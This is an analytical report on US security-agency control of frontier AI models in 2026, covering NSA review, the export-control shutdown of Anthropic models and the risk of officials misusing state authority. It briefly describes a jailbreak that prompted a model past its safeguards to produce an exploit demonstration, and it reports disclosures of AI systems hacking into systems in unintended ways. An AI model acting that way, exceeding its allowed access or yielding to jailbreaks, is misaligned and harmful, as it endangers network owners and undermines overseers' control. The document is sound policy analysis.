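# Security agency control of powerful AI systems and the misuse of state authority

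## What it means for a security agency to control an AI system

A government security agency controls an AI system to the extent that it can decide who examines the system, who uses it, where copies are kept and what work it does. States have long held such powers over nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and the United States has been extending them to commercial AI in stages. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, recounts that an order President Biden signed in 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, which calls for a voluntary arrangement through which companies can show models with advanced hacking ability to the government before releasing them more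 widely. Such powers are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states, but they also concentrate those abilities in the hands of officials, some of whom may use them without permission from the law or their superiors.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI systems, a term that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

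A security agency that obtains a general AI system for one purpose can also use it for others. According to The Cairo Review, in spring 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. Mythos is a general model, so an agency that obtains it to defend networks can also use it for translation, analysis and programming.

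A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems. Running the model costs far less, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it without further help from the company that trained it.

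Most customers of the leading commercial models never hold the weights. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the developer can log a request, refuse it, or cut the customer off. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, according to two unnamed people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions. If the agency had held the weights on its own machines, it might still have had to obey an order to stop using the model, but Anthropic could not have switched the model off.

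Developers also restrain their models with safeguards. They train the weights so that the model refuses some requests, and they run filters, separate programs on the company's servers that scan requests and answers and block some of them. A person who takes the weights does not need to run the filters and can train the model to stop refusing. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could do this and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. An official with lawful possession of the weights could do the same.

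### Four degrees of control

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving one for security testing. "Nationalisation" is just as imprecise. The Cairo Review would replace it with separate, narrower questions about who has custody of a model, who may release it, who may use it and who makes the final decision.

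- Inspecting a model means testing what it can do. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body.)
- Controlling a model's release means being able to delay, limit or stop it without possessing the model. The export-control order of June 2026 shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, by the count of De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.
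- Holding a model's weights, or custody, means possessing them and deciding who may run them. US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, is building infrastructure on which it could swap in any model its operators want, even an open-source Chinese one, as Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported.
- Commanding a model's use means setting it to work. The NSA has been testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One relayed.

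An agency can have some of these forms of control without others. The NSA used Mythos without holding its weights, as far as anyone has reported. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from serving a model that the department had no means of running. A custodian could also store the weights securely but have no authority to run them, which is roughly what a designer worried about abuse might want.

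A version of a model running inside a government environment is hard to classify. If company staff administer the installation and the contract lets them withdraw it, the government has a private connection to the company's model. The government has custody if its own staff can copy the files and start the model themselves, even if the contract uses another term.

Inspecting a model also creates risks. To test whether a model can break into a network, evaluators need a version that will try, and NIST acknowledges that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. During the test, officials therefore have a more dangerous tool than any customer can buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that model details and cyber-threat data that accumulate in federal systems make those systems a target.

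The national security bodies that assess whether AI models are too dangerous to release are now also under orders to use them. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs national security bodies to work with industry and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the memorandum also requires the systems they adopt to be controllable and to operate within the law.

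### Which agency does what

The NSA is the most relevant agency here. Its current director, Joshua Rudd, described the job before his confirmation in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). The agency's two core missions are signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is the interception of foreign communications and other electronic signals. The cybersecurity mission covers the government's most sensitive networks and those of the defence industry, and includes an AI Security Center that works on threats to AI systems. The director also commands Cyber Command, so one officer is responsible for spying, defence and attack. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director runs the interception work under the authority of both a Pentagon under secretary and the Director of National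 Intelligence.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, analyses intelligence for the president and carries out covert action on the president's instruction. It has no police powers, unlike the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which works under the Attorney General to investigate federal crimes and pursue foreign spies inside the United States. The FBI's use of an AI model may matter more than the CIA's to a citizen worried about abuse at home.

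The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president, but does not run the agencies' daily operations. In October 2026 Trump gave the director, Jay Clayton, a second post as White House "AI czar". Clayton is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and public interest groups, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The arrangement is unusual because the official whom the public would petition about AI also heads the intelligence community.

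The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, is a large customer for AI. Its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use shows that buying a model does not settle who controls how it is used.

The Commerce Department administers many export controls and houses the testing centre that most of the literature calls CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its official mission is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The director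 of the NSA makes the classified judgement on whether a model's hacking ability passes the threshold for special review.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, singles out that choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body as notable. The difficulty is that the NSA both defends American networks and intercepts foreign communications. Suppose it tests a model and watches it break into a common make of router. The agency wants the flaw repaired and the model kept from attackers, but it can also use both for interception, and they are more useful while few others have them. A decision to hold the model back could therefore serve both public safety and the agency's own advantage, and because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which weighed more.

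This concern is about the agency's position and does not show that the agency has distorted a judgement. There is also a serious case for the arrangement, because people who break into networks for a living are well placed to judge whether a model does it well, and a civilian office would have to borrow or rebuild that skill. Rudd made a similar argument for keeping the NSA and Cyber Command under one head, saying that their missions are inseparable and a split would slow both down.

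Moving the decision to Commerce would avoid an intelligence agency's conflict of interest but would not by itself produce a neutral judge. CAISSI's mission also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The centre is also open to political pressure. It has no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report of a plan to move three senior officials there outright. Some observers expect the closer relationship to bring the centre money and attention, while critics fear that it will lead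 to unwelcome findings being softened or buried.

### Rogue use

Rogue use occurs when officials, units or leaders use state authority or state-held technology beyond what the law or their legitimate superiors allow. It helps to sort cases by who is acting, because that determines who is left to stop them.

The first case is an employee acting alone, such as an analyst who has a model search intercepted messages for news of a former partner, or who copies the weights to sell them. Everyone above the analyst has a reason to prevent this, and the usual defences against insider threats (activity logs, narrow permissions, a second person's approval) are well suited to it.

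Those defences weaken when a unit or faction acts together, because the colleague who should give the second approval and the supervisor who reads the logs are both part of the plan. Someone outside the unit therefore has to monitor what it is doing, and needs the access to do so.

An agency's leaders can go further in misusing an AI system, because they write the internal rules, decide what is secret and appoint many of the people who check compliance. If a director has a model compile files on the legislators who oversee the agency, an internal audit office that reports to the director is a poor defence. The remaining checks are the courts, the legislature and the political leaders above the agency, which the director does not control.

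A head of government can also use agencies unlawfully, for example to spy on an opponent or to stay in office after losing an election. The chain of command then passes the abuse down instead of checking it, and each subordinate receives what looks like a valid instruction. The leader has no superior whose limits they could exceed, so the definition depends only on the law. The leader's order does not make an illegal act legal, but someone has to be willing to say so and refuse.

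Rogue use does not include conduct that is lawful but abusive. For example, a legislature might let an agency buy every citizen's location records and run a model over them to find likely protesters. Officials who did this would break no law, and even a perfect log would record only a permitted act. Kosiba promised that humans at the NSA would "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. If they do, the checks offer real protection against rogue use but none against lawful abuse, which has to be remedied by changing the law.

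It can be hard to tell whether an agency is acting lawfully. Agencies act on their own lawyers' reading of a statute, which is sometimes secret, and a court may reject that reading years later. When the reading is secret, outsiders have difficulty knowing whether the agency needs better policing or the statute needs rewriting.

### Why weights are not like uranium

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for guarding something dangerous against one's own officials, but an AI system's weights are a computer file rather than a physical material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its radiation, and a thief who takes some leaves less behind. Copying weights removes nothing, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Copying may leave a trace in records of network traffic or of who plugged in which device, but an insider who administers those records may be able to erase it. Recovering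 stolen uranium takes it away from the thief, but investigators who recover a copy of the weights can't tell from it how many others exist.

The copy also works as well as the original and does not wear out with use. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, notes that whoever extracts a model can reuse it at negligible marginal cost, and that a single saved version can stay unchanged across millions of requests. With enough chips, the holder can run many instances at once, each doing work that would otherwise need a trained person. This gives the holder a different kind of power from a stolen warhead, because a copied model could replace the large staff once needed to read a population's mail.

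Stolen weights are useless without computing hardware, and serving a frontier model to many users at once takes a great deal of it. That hardware is bulky, expensive and countable, so some proposals for custody start with the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a small number of data centres, so that someone can monitor all the work the model does. This depends on extremely strong security that another party can verify, including against insiders, and the paper warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* favours hardware that would itself enforce custody of the weights, but says this is not a complete solution.

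A model's weights also lose their advantage as better models appear, whereas stored uranium remains usable for decades. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, some openly downloadable models are already closing in on frontier systems in cyber tests. To stay at the frontier, an agency therefore needs new weights every few months, either from the companies that train them or from its own training programme.

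## Deciding which AI models need security review, and who decides

Before officials can inspect a model or delay its release, someone has to select it from the many that companies release each year. In the United States, the rules for selecting models start from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The written rules require very little of developers, but the practice that has developed around the order is much stricter, and the administration keeps most of it secret.

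### The procedure in the order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries the full text. Section 3 gives three departments 60 days to build the procedure: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). It works like this:

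1. The departments develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
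3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

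The wording does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. Defense One interprets it to mean that the director does decide this for each model. The arrangement would hardly work otherwise, because few people outside government can see the benchmark.

Under the order, officials have 30 days with the model, after which the developer may release it whatever they found. Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Another clause denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

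The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and use. The requirements on use matter most for the risk of rogue use. The administration has not published the terms that determine whether NSA staff may use the model against a foreign network during those 30 days or may only test it.

### From Mythos to a secret framework

A civilian office was already testing unreleased models when Trump signed the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, though these did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and in May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed further agreements for national security testing. The order gave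 the central judgement to the NSA and left the Commerce Department a consulting role, through NIST. Within days, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

The export-control order of 12 June shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and wrote that the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists these events and argues that together they amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

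The White House rejects that description. An official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This is narrowly correct, because no published rule requires a company to submit a model. But OpenAI did wait for approval, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for nineteen days has a strong reason to do the same.

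The choice of partners has departed furthest from the order's text. Anthropic used to decide who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that both lists now need explicit government approval. One of the sources said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but gives it no role in deciding who may use a model. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August, and nobody had published the criteria for joining them.

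The administration finished the framework on time, by 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, and a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns which models it covers, who may read it and whether a developer that takes part may still share models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent voices.)

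Officials told the companies at the August briefing that the tests would not cover open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, according to a leak reported in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The practical argument for the exemption is that a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA, and a review that slowed only American open models would send their users to Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Exempting open models seems odd to me, because a company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

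The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all the models" on the commercial market, but the order covers only those above the cyber threshold. In August he would not say whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased system.

In late September the heads of the large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed cases of such unintended hacking. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, as AI czar. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,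 the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Until then, intelligence officials both make the technical judgements on models and lead on policy.

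### The encryption episode of December 2026

The government's influence also reached research inside the laboratories. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

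In a statement of 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They added that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that NIST has approved to withstand quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography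 research*.

The NSA's more cautious guidance from that week tells operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But it does not declare any of them broken, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, and it accepts 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of a long-established method, as a stopgap. The guidance does not confirm a pause or the rejection of a model.

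The reports of a request to pause rely on unnamed sources. The New York Times and the Financial Times both reported it before Axios did, and as of 4 December neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. Under the reported terms, work could continue only in a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention such a request, but they argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like a reply to it. The claim that models were rejected has less support, since VandeHei gives no names, number or dates, and "several" may include the two Anthropic models whose withdrawal in June was public.

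If the reports are right, the request went beyond anything in the order, which deals with finished or nearly finished models approaching release. There was a reasonable case for it, because a stolen method for breaking encryption would do harm long before the world could replace the affected software. But the NSA also had an interest in a pause, which would have left fewer others doing work it was doing itself. Cornelißen, citing the New York Times by way of another outlet, writes that the agency had spent months using AI to examine encryption standards and kept the results secret. The agency had made a comparable request around 1980, when it asked academics to submit cryptography papers for voluntary review.

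### An intelligence agency or a civilian office as judge

The December episode is the best argument so far for making the NSA the judge. Someone had to work out quickly whether new mathematics endangered the internet, and most of the people who can do that are at the NSA. VandeHei goes further, calling it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis.

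The case for a civilian office rests on trust as well as on the NSA's conflict of interest. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) compares AI review with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where agencies publish criteria and leave records that courts and outside experts can examine. Hickok argues that few foreign governments will rely on the NSA to certify AI systems for them. That is also a commercial problem for American developers, since foreign buyers have reason to distrust certification by an agency that spies on their networks.

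Britain has tried to combine civilian control with help from intelligence specialists. Its AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but grew out of a 2023 taskforce whose advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. When ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security and told it to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute also publishes test results. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint results, including cyber tests, for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

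However, the institute is not a regulator. It needs developers' consent to test their models and cannot stop a release, so Britain has never had to settle who would make the unpopular decision to block one. Outsiders also cannot see how much the intelligence services influence what the institute tests or withholds.

An American system could still borrow this division of labour. The NSA would run the classified tests, and an official outside the intelligence agencies would decide whether to restrict the model and would sign the written reasons. That official would depend on the NSA's account of the results unless the civilian office had a few testers with security clearances who could rerun the tests. The American centre would struggle to keep such people on its present budget.

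### A secret or a published threshold

Hickok criticizes the order but accepts the main argument for secrecy, which is that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known threshold. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argues more broadly against fixed rules, saying a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

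Export rules suggest a way to avoid much of this problem. De Mooy points out that for decades they have included public limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A company could read the rule and know whether it needed to ask for approval, but nobody could learn from the key length how the NSA would attack the product.

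The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. The earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows this number before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the expensive hardware used. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and further training after the main run can add dangerous skills with little extra computation. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only as an initial screen for when developers should come in for review, followed by capability tests.

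Combining a published screen with a classified benchmark looks better than using either a secret threshold or a public one alone. Publishing the screen reveals little, and officials can still use the classified benchmark to decide what happens to the models the screen catches. They would need to revise the screen often, which would partly answer Cairncross's objection, and they would need the power to call in a model that fell below it but had plainly dangerous abilities.

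### Hacking alone or wider risks

The order covers only cyber capability. That makes the NSA a suitable reviewer, since it knows about hacking but has no special competence in fields such as virology. A short delay also does some good against hacking, because if a model finds a flaw in a common operating system, trusted partners can repair it before criminals get the same model. Thirty days would do much less against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can make a population immune in a month.

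But a general model that is harmless on the cyber benchmark may be dangerous in other ways, and the order doesn't require anyone to check for them. Hickok objects that the order leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. Tests built around finding software bugs could also miss the kind of mathematical ability that led to the encryption discoveries. De Mooy adds that important capabilities increasingly arise when several models work together, which a review of one model at a time will not catch.

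The framework could widen the review without giving the NSA more to judge by requiring the Commerce Department centre's findings on biological and chemical risks before a release decision. This would slow the review and give officials more chances to object.

### What a 30-day hold costs

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had its successor, Mythos 5, on the market by 12 June, about two months later. If a model has 60 days before a better one replaces it, and it cost $300 million to produce (a round figure in the "hundreds of millions" range), it must bring in $5 million a day above its running costs to earn that back in time.

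If the government holds this model for 30 days and the successor still comes out on schedule, the developer has only 30 of the 60 days left and needs $10 million a day. If the government then also required a partner-only stage as long as GPT-5.6's, which lasted 12 days from the preview to the reported approval, 42 of the 60 days would pass before the public could buy access.

If every model is instead held for a month, each release moves back a month, including the successor, and each model keeps its 60 days of sales. The developer loses a month's income once and then stays a month behind any competitor that skips the review. Moonshot, a Chinese company, became such a competitor in July when it launched its open-weight model Kimi K3. The Next Web reported that K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark.

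The review may also place almost no burden on the developer. The order lets a developer hand over a model that is still under development, so the government's 30 days can run alongside the company's own safety tests. The company can meanwhile use the model for its own programming and research, because the order does not restrict in-house use. The burden depends largely on when the 30 days begin, and De Mooy notes that the handling of GPT-5.6 left this undefined, along with the grounds for an extension and what happens when the period ends.

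The security benefit of a hold also shrinks with time. A hold protects people only until a comparable model appears outside the review, and only if defenders use that time to fix weaknesses. If such a model is three weeks away, a fourth week of the hold adds very little protection.

### Signs that a review is failing

De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures for how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, together with prompt notice of any restriction. Without such figures outsiders can judge the review only by its side effects, but several of those would be telling:

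- Holds run past their limit and officials cite no legal power for the extension. De Mooy's remedy is release by default when the time expires, unless the government invokes a named authority and gives its reasons.
- Access follows political or commercial ties. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other, or that delays a company whose competitor the president's family has invested in. Rejected applicants who cannot get a reason would be an early symptom.
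- Outcomes stop varying with the evidence. If every model passes, the review may be a formality, and if some fail without a written explanation, developers cannot tell what to fix and nobody can tell why they failed.
- Flaws that a model uncovers during review stay unrepaired. A gap between what reviewers find and what they pass on to software makers would suggest that the NSA is keeping some for its own use.
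- Companies stop volunteering bad news. The laboratories reported their encryption findings unprompted and, by most accounts, were then asked to stop the research. A developer that kept quiet would have received no such request, and if others draw that conclusion the government will learn about the next discovery late.
- The serious incidents come from models that the review never saw, such as open-weight releases or older models with new training. The threshold is then in the wrong place, however well the NSA tests what passes it.

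## Legal powers to restrict or take over a private company's model

Companies join the government's voluntary review partly because of what might happen if they refuse. No American statute sets up a licensing system for frontier models, so an official who wants to stop a release or take over a model has to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models.

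### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said officials had approved its release.

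Three days later, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

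The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside the company's.

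Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

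That comparison is specific enough for others to check, but it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. A jailbreak that gives harmless results on one task may give worse ones on another. Officials had reason to worry about that before anyone had checked, but they have not shown that they then checked. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

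On 26 June Lutnick eased the ban by allowing a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and by letting Anthropic's own foreign staff regain access. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

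Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out. The company would detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Neither side has disclosed the exact terms. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and he offered no criteria, hearing or appeal. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the ban.)

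Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations after the licence requirement ended. That restriction now depended on a private understanding between Anthropic and the government, which is harder for an excluded customer to challenge than a formal order.

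### A request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

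The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about it. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the company scheduled the general release for 9 July.

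Officials need no legal power to make a request. But Kessler later told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. A company that agrees under such pressure has no formal order to challenge in court.

### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that might also have military uses. Exporters normally look up their product on a list published by BIS to see whether they need a licence for a given country. BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it confidentially that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment.

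BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia and other exporters about sales to China. The letters usually concern specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented. The procedure has fewer internal checks than a licence application. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to sign off on a letter, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

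Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

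Both have problems. Four House members, two from each party, asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. And the risk that the models could be diverted to Chinese or Russian intelligence does not obviously justify barring a Canadian hospital from using them. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the concern to restrict all foreigners regardless of country or purpose.

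### Whether remote use is an export

Under the regulations, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer in its office, the release is treated as an export to Brazil, called a deemed export. This rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Model weights fit the rule fairly well because anyone who has them has the technology itself. If the weights are controlled, an employer that gives a foreign engineer access to them has probably released the technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, so Lutnick could not rely on it.

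A lawyer in Toronto who uses Fable receives its answers but not its weights. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote access to cloud software as outside the agency's rules when no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on BIS's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

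The government's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If those answers can transfer the model's abilities, giving access to the model begins to look like a transfer of technology. But by the same argument, sharing object code would count as a release, since object code can also be reverse-engineered with enough work.

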